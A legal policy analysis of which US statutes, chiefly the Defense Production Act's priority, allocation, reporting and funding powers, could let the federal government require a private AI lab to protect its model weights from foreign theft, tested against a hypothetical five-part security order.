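# Legal powers the US government could use to impose security on private AI labs

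## What securing an AI lab would mean, and which powers scenario writers assume

Several US laws let the federal government direct private companies, or keep what they know secret, for national security reasons. Congress wrote the oldest of these laws early in the Cold War, with factories, weapons and nuclear physics in mind. Whether the government could use them to make a private AI developer protect its models from foreign spies is unsettled.

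The laws that come up most often are the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president broad authority over private industry; the rules on classified information; the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention; and the facility clearance system, which determines whether a company may handle classified information. Contract terms and export controls also belong on the list because officials used both against an AI developer in 2026.

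### What there is to steal

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The model learns them in training, and they determine how it responds to anything a user types. The security scale that later writers use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. The report concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the data, the improvements in method and the computing time. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

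A thief avoids that expense. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture (how the network that uses the weights is arranged), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. So whoever copies the file more or less has the model. The owner still has it too, but no longer controls who uses it or for what, because the company's monitoring and usage limits run only on its own servers.

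Frontier model weights run to terabytes, and an outgoing transfer that large is easier to notice or slow down than a leaked memo. A lab's methods are much harder to protect. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of them could leak in a short conversation.

RAND grades protection on a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, by the most capable attacker a lab would probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most professional hackers who attack opportunistically, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state agencies. SL5 is meant for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and RAND claims only that it could "plausibly" stop most of them. Dean (2025) adds attacker budgets to the scale in *Security Forecast*, from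 up to $1,000 for the amateur to up to $1 billion and a team of about 1,000 people for the most capable attacker. At SL2, for example, a lab would require staff to use hardware security keys for sensitive work. At SL5, it would keep the model weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no outside connection.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. In December 2024, Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2, assuming that around 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. That estimate came from outside the labs and is nearly two years old, so it is a poor guide to their security today.

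A lawyer drafting an order in 2024 to "reach SL5" would also have faced the problem that nobody had fully specified SL5. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and the experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify the level.

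### What the scenario writers assume

Writers of advanced-AI scenarios generally expect the government to step in once a theft happens or looks likely, but they say much less about the law it would use.

The most detailed example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model weights China steals in February 2027. The table lists the steps the government takes to tighten security before and after the theft, and one plan it holds in reserve. The right-hand column shows the legal basis for each, if the main text gives one.

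| Step in 2027 | Legal basis given |
|---|---|
| February: extra security requirements for OpenBrain | Its contract with the Defense Department |
| February: military and intelligence staff join its security team | None |
| May: security clearances for everyone who works on its models | The same contract |
| May: some of the same measures at rival companies | None |
| August: an order to restrict its internet connections further | None |
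| August: wiretaps on its employees | None |
| August, in reserve: transfer of rivals' datacentres to OpenBrain | The Defense Production Act |

The contract provides most of the legal basis for the security measures, because OpenBrain agrees to it. In the summary of AI 2027, the company's leaders sign to stay in the president's good graces. AI 2027 doesn't explain the legal basis for security measures imposed without a company's agreement. A contract with OpenBrain cannot bind its rivals, yet they end up with some of the same measures. Wiretaps have a familiar legal route, through a court order, though the story does not mention one. The order to restrict internet connections most needs a statute behind it, since it tells a private firm how to run its own network. The only statute mentioned is the Defense Production Act, which officials hold in reserve as a way to move computing power from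 one company to another, not to keep spies out.

In his security supplement, Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, mostly treats the government as a source of help. He expects private companies to need significant government support and resources to withstand a foreign state. He may well be right, but offering help raises few legal problems unless a lab declines it, or accepts the help and refuses the conditions.

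Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the Manhattan Project as an analogy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a similar project for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and that Washington would decide to commit fully. He thought the result might look more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than like outright nationalisation. This again suggests that the government would rely on contracts. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for a government programme, but it does not provide legal authority over an existing company that objects.

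*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the government has merged AI development into a single project under its own control. It is more explicit about the legal basis, though only in a footnote, which suggests that centralisation "may be possible" under the Defense Production Act.

jhallard's essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* suggests that the wording of particular statutes hardly matters. It leaves the legal analysis to others and assumes that a government with enough at stake can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, wrote the essay in response to a dispute in February 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service.

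This may be right in the long run, but it overlooks the short-term obstacles. New law needs Congress, and emergency powers mostly come from statutes with their own limits, which a company can dispute in court. Time would also be the government's scarcest resource. Dean estimated that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to take a lab from SL3 to SL5, without allowing for a lawsuit. If a judge suspended the government's order in the first week, the weights would stay as exposed as before while the case continued.

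### A test order

Whether the government could secure a lab is too vague a question to answer without specific demands. In discussing the February threat, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) said that what the Defense Production Act can do depends entirely on what the government demands. It therefore helps to define the demands first and test each law against the same set.

Imagine a lab that trains frontier models in its own and rented datacentres. It has some federal contracts, all of them unclassified. Many of its researchers are foreign nationals. It has no facility clearance. One morning it receives a federal order, the test order, with five demands:

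1. Guard the weights to a standard meant to stop a foreign state.
2. Vet the staff.
3. Keep the weights and the training methods away from foreigners, and publish neither.
4. Report security breaches to the government and admit its inspectors.
5. Move training to a site that the government has approved.

Each demand addresses a real weakness. The first corresponds to SL4 or SL5, where, according to RAND, security starts to reduce a lab's productivity and convenience considerably. The second addresses methods of stealing weights that firewalls don't stop, such as bribery, extortion and getting a planted candidate hired. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with authorised access had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical.

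The third demand would disrupt this lab the most, because it would shut many of its researchers out of their work. It is also the hardest to police, because it alone covers methods as well as weights. The fourth lets the government check whether the lab is complying. The fifth reflects RAND's view that SL5 would mean rethinking how companies build datacentres. A lab cannot easily retrofit an office park, and it may not own the buildings where it trains its models.

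The test order is about who else might get hold of the lab's model. None of its five demands would require the lab to hand the model to the government or loosen its terms of use. Because the February threat was about what the military could do with a model, an argument that works in one case may fail in the other.

### Command, condition and persuasion

The government can get what the test order requires in three ways. It can command the lab to comply, with penalties for refusal. It can make compliance a condition of something the lab wants, such as a contract, a licence or a clearance. Or it can persuade the lab to comply voluntarily.

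The law treats the three very differently. A command needs legal authority from the start, and the lab can challenge it in court. A condition needs less authority because the lab can refuse it and forgo what the government is offering. The pressure a condition exerts depends on how much the lab wants that offer. A lab that earns nearly all its money from private customers could give up a few unclassified contracts and carry on as before, but would find it much harder to give up permission to serve customers abroad.

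The government needs no special power to persuade a lab to improve its security, but persuasion doesn't oblige the lab to act. The government can share intelligence about who is attacking the lab, lend it specialists, or ask it to adopt security measures. A lab that fears Chinese spies as much as the government does may be glad to agree, but it can change its mind later, when the measures start to slow its research.

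In practice the three overlap. A request from an official who could cancel the lab's contracts is hard to tell apart from a threat. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders sign a contract, which is formally a condition, because they fear losing the president's favour. In jhallard's scenario, a dispute over contract terms escalates until the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier, because staff and investors have left.

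If the lab challenges a command in court, the judge must decide whether any statute grants the government this kind of power, whether the particular order falls within that power, and whether the Constitution forbids the order even if the statute allows it. A president has no general authority to tell companies how to run their affairs, so an order that rests on no act of Congress is immediately vulnerable. Even a law that clearly allows the government to direct the use of industrial facilities may leave it doubtful whether the government can order a lab to vet its engineers. For the test order, the constitutional question would arise mainly over the ban on publication, the inspections and the forced move to another site.

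Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. How much the doctrine would threaten the test order is debatable. The order binds only one company, so it looks modest compared with a rule for a whole industry. But a judge would see that if the government can do this to one lab under an old, generally worded statute, it can do it to all of them.

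### The state of the argument before 2026

In its July 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI considered whether the government could build a comprehensive system of AI oversight from powers it already had. The system would track and license both advanced AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and would license the models' release. LawAI's short answer was "no". It said a complete system would need substantial new legislation and that, in the great majority of cases, the executive should not create something that large by fiat.

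LawAI ranked the Defense Production Act first among the powers the government could use, followed by export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency), conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. Foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act and a provision of the Communications Act of 1934 ranked lower. On a generous reading, that provision might let a president close or seize datacentres in an emergency. LawAI deliberately included powers that it thought the government was unlikely to use, and others that it expected to meet serious legal challenges.

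That "no" does not rule out the test order, which is much smaller than a licensing system for an industry. Powers too weak or scattered to support the whole regime might still be enough to make one lab report its breaches or keep its weights in the country. The memorandum's abstract also omits the Invention Secrecy Act and facility clearances, although both deal more directly with secrets than consumer protection law does. LawAI did not estimate the odds in any lawsuit, because the outcome would depend too heavily on how an agency used the power. In 2024 no lab had yet disputed such an order, so there was no example to judge by. The threat of February 2026 and an export order to Anthropic that June gave lawyers actual demands to argue about.

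## The Defense Production Act: orders to accept and prioritise work

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, he probably had Title I in mind. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Federal agencies use the priority power every day. An order to secure model weights would have to rely on the power to compel acceptance or the power to allocate, and lawyers disagree about how far either power extends.

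### What Title I authorises

All three powers come from one sentence, section 101(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*. The first power, priority, lets the president require a company to perform contracts that he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense before it performs any others. Contracts with this priority are called rated orders, and the Defense Department alone places about 300,000 of them a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) by James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. For an AI company, priority would mean giving the government the same service as other customers, only sooner, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) by Alan Rozenshtein, also a law professor.

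To ensure that such orders get priority, the president may also require their "acceptance and performance" by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Baker points out that the wording is ambiguous about whether a contract must already exist. Section 101(a) refers to performance "under contracts or orders", which suggests that it must, but "acceptance" suggests that a company can be made to take on a new one. The power excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use a rated order to make anyone work for the government.

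Allocation is the broadest of the three powers. It lets the president decide how and to what extent materials, services and facilities are shared out, "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense calls for. Congress added the word "services" in 1991. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the power since then, except to designate aircraft for a reserve air fleet. Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic as a use of it, though he agrees that the power is largely untested. Nobody has established what "conditions" the government may attach.

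Section 101(b) sets the main limit on these powers. The president may not use them to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. Congress wrote this limit in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, and President Trump made the required findings for health supplies in March 2020. The limit would probably do little to protect a lab that sells access to its models but keeps the weights private, because an order about how one company secures its weights doesn't control general distribution. A lab that publishes its weights would have a better argument, because an order to stop publishing them would cut off the public's supply.

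The Act's definition of "national defense" goes well beyond the armed forces. It covers programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, some assistance to foreign countries, and directly related activities. It also expressly includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

### When a company can refuse

The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. A rated order is marked DO, or DX for the most urgent programmes. It must state a specific delivery date, so "immediately" is not enough. The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, although an emergency order can require an answer within six hours. The company may not charge the government more than it would for a comparable unrated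 order.

The rules also give companies several grounds for refusal. Four could matter to a lab that received a rated order for better security.

| Ground for refusal | How it would apply to a security order |
|---|---|
| The company cannot deliver by the stated date | Strong for SL5. The lab would have to reject the date and offer the earliest one it could meet |
| The buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale or payment | Weak, because labs have no regular terms for selling their own security |
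| The company doesn't supply the item or perform the service | Strong, if the lab sells only access to models |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | Strong, since a lab's internal security is work it does for itself |

Each of these grounds applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could tell the lab that it may not rely on them. The dispute would then depend on the statute itself, and on whether Congress meant companies to accept work of this kind.

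A company has less room to refuse an allocation order. Under the default rule in eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, it must accept and comply with every one it receives. But Commerce's stated policy is to reserve allocation for shortages that priority ratings cannot solve. An order meant to prevent theft would fit that policy poorly, because nothing is in short supply.

Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier lab, but the prison term would deter its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. Section 707 of the Act protects a company that obeys from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. So a customer whose service suffered because the lab was carrying out a federal order would have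 trouble suing for breach of contract. Baker doubts that the protection extends to tort claims, such as one for an injury caused by a defective product.

### The case for using Title I on a reluctant lab

The argument that Title I could compel a lab to protect its weights depends on three claims: that security is a service, or a condition the government can impose when it allocates services; that the lab can provide it; and that providing it would promote the national defense.

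Security is hard to classify as a service because a lab sells access to its models but guards the weights for its own sake, and no customer pays for that protection. A contract needs a buyer and something to deliver. The government could try to create both by offering to pay the lab to protect an asset that matters to the country. The Act's definition of services offers some support, since Rozenshtein notes that it includes the development of a critical technology item. A government lawyer might describe building an SL5 network as part of developing a frontier model, but a judge might decide that the government was really regulating the lab, not buying a service from it.

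Allocation does not require a sale. Suppose the government allocated part of the lab's model capacity to the Defense Department, on condition that the lab protected the weights. The statute's reference to "conditions" gives that order some legal basis. The lab could respond by securing only the department's copy of the model. That would protect the department's supply without making theft much harder, because a thief needs only one copy. To be useful, the condition would have to cover every copy of the weights, the research network and the people who use it. The government would then be regulating the whole company on the basis of the small share of capacity it had allocated.

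Whether the lab is "capable" depends on the standard. RAND's view in 2024 was that no one could yet achieve SL5. The president makes the finding of capability, and a court might defer to him, but that would not make the work possible by the delivery date. Dean's 12-month estimate also assumed a top-priority government effort, not a lab working alone under protest. The objection is much weaker if the government asks for less, such as hardware security keys, which a lab can buy within a week.

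Even a lab able to do the work could object that it doesn't sell what the government is ordering. Baker found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the broad view that companies must accept contracts even for products they don't ordinarily make. He thinks that if Congress intends this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The pandemic didn't settle the matter. General Motors and Ford, which don't normally make ventilators, worked with companies that do, and officials seem to have resolved such questions case by case.

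The claim about national defense is the easiest for the government to support. Section 101(a) leaves the judgment largely to the president, although under a 2012 executive order a cabinet secretary must first determine in writing that the programme is necessary or appropriate. The lab could still challenge a finding based on critical infrastructure. The Act defines that term as assets whose loss or degradation would be debilitating, but a stolen model keeps working for its owner, and the harm comes from what the thief can do with it. The government could avoid this argument by relying on homeland security or, if the military uses the model, on that use. Baker expects lawsuits claiming that officials have stretched the Act beyond its traditional idea of national defense. That claim looks weak when the government is trying to keep a foreign state from stealing a strategically important technology.

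The argument is therefore weakest on what the government would be ordering, rather than on its reasons for ordering it. The major questions doctrine makes that weakness worse. The Supreme Court recently relied on the doctrine to strike down most of the administration's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein thinks it also favours a narrow reading of Title I. He recognises, though, that the government would have a stronger position than in many such cases, because Congress plainly authorised some economic compulsion in the Act. That authorisation helps less the further an order goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

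### The February 2026 threat

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until Friday to agree to the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts be changed within 180 days to allow "any lawful use". He said that if Anthropic refused, the Defense Production Act would let the government compel it to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

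Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, distinguished two demands the government might make. It could ask for the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or it could make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints.

Each side had a plausible case on the demand for Claude without the restrictions. The government could say that the product was the same model with the same weights, and that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy was part of the service, and that it sold unrestricted Claude to nobody. It could also point to the rule letting companies refuse buyers who won't accept their regular terms. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

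Retraining looked much more like an order for a new product, and Rozenshtein compared it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority the government wanted. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps, so the government would have a firmer basis under the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question that a security order mostly would not.

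The same distinction applies to security. A rated order for ordinary access to a model asks for an existing product, as does an order for a version that runs on an isolated network, if the lab already sells one. An order to rebuild the company's security does not ask for an existing product, and in one way it is harder to defend than forced retraining. Retraining would at least give the Pentagon a retrained model, whereas moving a lab's weights to a network with no outside connection would give the government nothing it could use.

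A judge might have less sympathy for a lab that challenged a security order than for Apple. The FBI wanted Apple to weaken the protection it had built for its own customers, and Apple had obvious reasons to object. A lab ordered to protect its weights would have to argue that the government was requiring too much security. It could cite the cost, lost research time and the departure of foreign staff.

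A lab that wanted to fight an order would probably comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes do this within days. The lab would have its best argument for immediate suspension if the order required it to dismiss researchers or abandon a datacentre, because those steps, unlike installing better monitoring, would be hard to reverse if the order turned out to be unlawful.

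The government might not need to win in court, because the mere availability of a power can, as Baker observed in 2021, give officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation. In February, Anthropic was isolated because other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Hegseth had also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a contracting designation that the government later used against it. Rozenshtein pointed out that it is hard to see how a company can be both a security risk to its customers and so essential that the government must compel it to sell. A lab that received the test order could not make the same complaint, because the government would be claiming that its model was valuable and badly guarded, and both could be true.

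### Helping a willing lab

Title I is much more useful when the lab wants to improve its security but cannot get the equipment quickly enough. The government would give the lab a rated contract, and the lab would have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, who would pass it on to theirs. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that needs semiconductors for a navigation system must use its customer's rating to order them, and the chipmaker must put that order ahead of unrated work. A lab could use a rating to get chips, network hardware or specialist services ahead of commercial buyers.

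In this case, the suppliers already sell the equipment and the lab has agreed to install it. The statute and the rules plainly cover that transaction, so nobody has to decide whether security is a product. Section 707 protects the suppliers from claims by other customers whose deliveries are late as a result.

The rules still limit how a company can use rated orders. It generally cannot place them unless it has received one, and it may not use them to get more than it needs or to get items earlier than it needs them. It also needs specific authority to use them for items that improve or expand its own plant, unless the items go into a construction project covered by a rated order. This last limit matters at SL5, where much of the work would be rebuilding datacentres. The Defense Department or Commerce could give the authority, but someone would have to request it.

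This use of Title I also fits the supporting role Dean expects the government to play, and it lets the lab decide whether to improve security.

### A power that keeps expiring

Most of the Act, including the power in section 101(a), is temporary. Congress has reauthorised its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It has occasionally missed the deadline, as in 2025, when the authorities lapsed on 30 September. In November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, and it later extended them to 30 September 2026.

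The current deadline is 11 December 2026. The Senate text of the stopgap funding law, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), simply replaced the previous date with this one. The House approved the stopgap by 370 votes to 48, according to the trade association ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

When members of Congress returned from their Thanksgiving recess at the end of November, they had not settled what would follow. Another stopgap appeared inevitable, CBS News reported in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White House had suggested that it could run until 31 March. A new funding bill would renew the Defense Production Act only if it included a provision to do so, as the last one did. Another possible route is the annual defense authorisation bill, which Congress used for the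 last long renewal, in fiscal year 2019. The current bill had stalled in the Senate by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

A lapse wouldn't cancel work already under way. During the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that companies still had to carry out existing rated contracts, but agencies could not issue new ones. Agencies could arguably still place new orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating. A lab would remain bound after a lapse by a rated security contract it accepted on 10 December, but could ignore a first order that arrived on 12 December. It is less clear whether an allocation order would survive, because the clause that preserves existing obligations covers those "entered into", and an allocation order is a command rather than an agreement.

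Four sections of the Act never expire. They contain the liability protection, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies, the review of foreign investment, and a limit on wage and price controls. Section 101(c) also survives. It lets the government direct materials and services to maximise domestic energy supplies, which might help to get electricity equipment to a datacentre. None of these provisions would let the government order a lab to guard its weights.

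### What H.R. 7688 would change

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and rewrite parts of Title I. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. It had no Senate companion bill in mid-August, when the Congressional Research Service published *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

That overview describes the bill as confining Title I to three situations: a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. But the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, places the emergency condition inside section 101(b), so the condition applies only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The overview also treats the existing findings in section 101(b) as a condition on all of Title I. That reading is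 hard to reconcile with present practice, because the Defense Department could hardly place 300,000 rated orders a year if the president had to find a critical shortage first.

Under the wording as introduced, the emergency condition would not apply to most orders to a single lab. Even on the broader reading, the president could meet the condition by declaring a national emergency himself. The lab might then argue that foreign spying on AI companies was not an emergency, but courts have rarely second-guessed such declarations.

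Two less prominent changes could matter more. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to find an order necessary for the national defense. A lab could then argue that a milder measure would have been enough. But the House version would also let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. The grounds for refusing a rated order are set by regulation, so a lab could lose them. The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, which would still be too small to deter a frontier lab.

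### The test order under Title I

The demand to guard the weights against a foreign state has the best chance if the government ties it to something it is buying. It could place a rated order for access to the model and require the lab to protect the weights used to provide that access. If the lab refused, the government could turn to allocation and its "conditions". Either way, the government would have a reasonable legal case for securing its own installation but a weak one for securing the rest of the company. Setting a price would also be difficult. Baker says that nothing in the Act requires companies to accept less than fair market value, but SL5 security for a frontier lab has no market price because nobody sells it.

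The forced move to an approved site comes closer to the Act's original purpose, because section 101(a) expressly covers facilities. The government could use ratings to get a secure datacentre built, and allocation to reserve space in it for the lab. It is less clear that the Act lets the government make the lab leave its present site, though officials might try to do so indirectly, by allocating the lab's rented computing capacity to somebody else. AI 2027 describes a contingency plan to transfer rivals' datacentres to OpenBrain. That plan fits the wording of Title I better than any of the scenario's security measures, because it distributes something scarce.

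The Act is poorly suited to keeping the weights and methods from foreigners or preventing their publication. The government could call a model a service or a material and direct who may receive it. But a training method that a researcher remembers is neither, and excluding her from her own team does not allocate anything. The Act is also poorly suited to vetting staff. A rated order cannot impose a contract of employment, and a lab would argue that an order to vet its staff rewrites their existing contracts. The government could more plausibly require vetting for the few people who work on the government's own installation, but hundreds of others in this lab might still be able to reach the weights.

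Title I is least useful for making the lab report breaches and admit inspectors. A buyer can ask for reports about its own order, but the government wants information about the whole company, including the parts it buys nothing from. Title VII of the same Act would be better for this, and the Biden administration based its reporting rule for AI developers on it.

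## The Defense Production Act: reports, inspections, subsidies and voluntary agreements

Section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, gives the government its clearest power to find out how well an AI lab protects its model weights. The president can use it to demand information from a company and inspect its premises, but not to make the company fix any weaknesses. If the lab is willing to fix them, the government could use Title III to pay for equipment and section 708 to let competitors work together on the problem with some protection from antitrust law.

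### What section 705 lets the government demand

The section appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require a company to keep records and file reports, and he may inspect its records, premises and property and take sworn testimony. The words "or otherwise" let an agency send out a compulsory questionnaire without first writing a regulation or serving a subpoena.

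The power applies to "any person", so it covers a lab that has no federal contracts. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act. Congress made that easier to show in 2003 by allowing the president to collect information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. An agency must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry in advance and check that no other responsible agency already has adequate data.

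Wilful refusal carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying a rated order, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. A lab that turned inspectors away might argue that the Constitution required a warrant, but the Act explicitly authorizes inspection of premises.

Officials may not publish information that the president considers confidential, or that the company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks a year in prison. But the rule does not protect the information from spies. One agency would hold detailed accounts of how every frontier lab guards its weights, which would be very useful to anyone planning to steal the weights.

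It is unclear whether the power would survive a lapse of the Act. Section 705 gives it to the president for two years after a lapse, but that section is itself one of the Act's temporary ones, so a lab that received its first demand after a lapse could argue that the power had expired.

### The 2023 duty to report on weights

President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could be good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

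Each company had to report who owned and possessed the weights of these models, and what physical and cybersecurity measures it had taken to protect them. It also had to describe how it protected the training process against sophisticated threats, and give the results of safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports on the previous three months and plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports with no changes. Companies would also have had to answer the department's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements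 for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Commerce gave two reasons for using the Defense Production Act to collect reports on the security of private companies' weights. The main one was that defense manufacturers would need to build advanced models into military equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know which models were secure enough to use. Commerce also said the reports would help it decide whether investment was needed to prevent foreign adversaries from stealing models. The supply argument fits the Act better, because a lab can still supply the military after its models are stolen. The theft argument is closer to the purpose of the test order.

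Republicans objected that Biden was using a law about wartime production to regulate a civilian industry, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. The wartime objection is weak, since agencies use the Act every day in peacetime. The objection to regulation is stronger, because an open-ended quarterly reporting duty on one industry looks more like supervision than a study. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, raised a technical objection to using computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

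President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. The revocation did not change section 705, so a president could ask the labs the same questions again.

### Can a duty to report become a duty to be secure?

The order's reporting duty did not require a lab to protect its weights. A lab that had taken no precautions could have complied by saying so. Section 705 would not have let Commerce go much further, because it only authorises ways of getting information. It would not cover an order to disconnect the training network from the internet, for example.

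Of the requirements section 705 allows, record-keeping comes closest to ordering a security measure. The government could require a lab to log everyone who opens or copies the weights. A lab without such a log would have to create one, which would improve its security by making theft by an employee easier to detect. The government could defend the requirement because a log is a record. An order to cut the number of people with access to 30 would control access, and section 705 would not authorize it.

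It is less clear whether the power to require reports covers security tests. Suppose Commerce told the lab to hire outside hackers, have them try to steal the weights, and report the result. The lab could argue that the government may ask only for information that already exists. The government could reply that most reports take some work to produce, and that the power to require them would accomplish little if companies could avoid it by not gathering the information. A court could reasonably agree with either side. An agency would be on safer legal ground sending its own inspectors, because the statute expressly allows inspection.

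Breach reports are clearly information, but the government would still have to show how they relate to administering the Act. It would do better to require them from every lab above some threshold, as part of a continuing assessment of the industry, rather than single out one company. Regulations under the Act normally need 30 days of public comment, but if the matter is urgent, section 709 lets officials issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards.

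The reports could still put pressure on the lab. Commerce intended to use them to decide which models were secure enough for defense products, so a lab with poor security might have lost that business. The lab in the test order could probably manage without it.

### What Title III could pay for

If the lab lacks money or equipment, the government can offer both. Section 303 of the Act lets the president make purchases and fund production to "create, maintain, protect, expand, or restore" industrial capabilities essential for the national defense. Government lawyers could reasonably cite the word "protect" to justify spending on security. Title III also provides for loans and loan guarantees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

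Section 303(e) lets the government install equipment it owns in "plants, factories, and other industrial facilities owned by private persons" if the president determines that this will aid the national defense. The government may also provide for changes to the buildings, and later sell the equipment to the buildings' owner. For an AI lab, the equipment could be an isolated network or the devices that store encryption keys. Section 303 doesn't define an industrial facility, but a datacentre seems more likely to qualify than a research office.

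The facility's owner must agree to waive certain environmental claims against the government and to cover some claims by third parties, so it is difficult to force equipment on an owner who refuses. In a rented datacentre, the owner is the landlord, who could block an upgrade the lab wanted.

Before signing a contract under section 303(a), the president must personally make three findings in writing: that the item is essential to the national defense, that US industry can't reasonably be expected to provide it in time without his action, and that the contract is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. The finding about industry would be hard to justify if a rich lab wanted help with ordinary security, but easier for SL5, which RAND doubts a lab could reach alone.

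The Act's spending limits apply to the total outstanding for a shortage. Suppose the president identifies a shortage of secure datacentre capacity for frontier models, and the government agrees to buy $35 million of security work at one of a lab's sites. The work can begin once the president makes the required findings and notifies the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee. If the lab later asks for another $25 million to do the same at a second site, the total would be $60 million. Because that is more than $50 million, the government must notify the committees of the new spending and wait 30 days.

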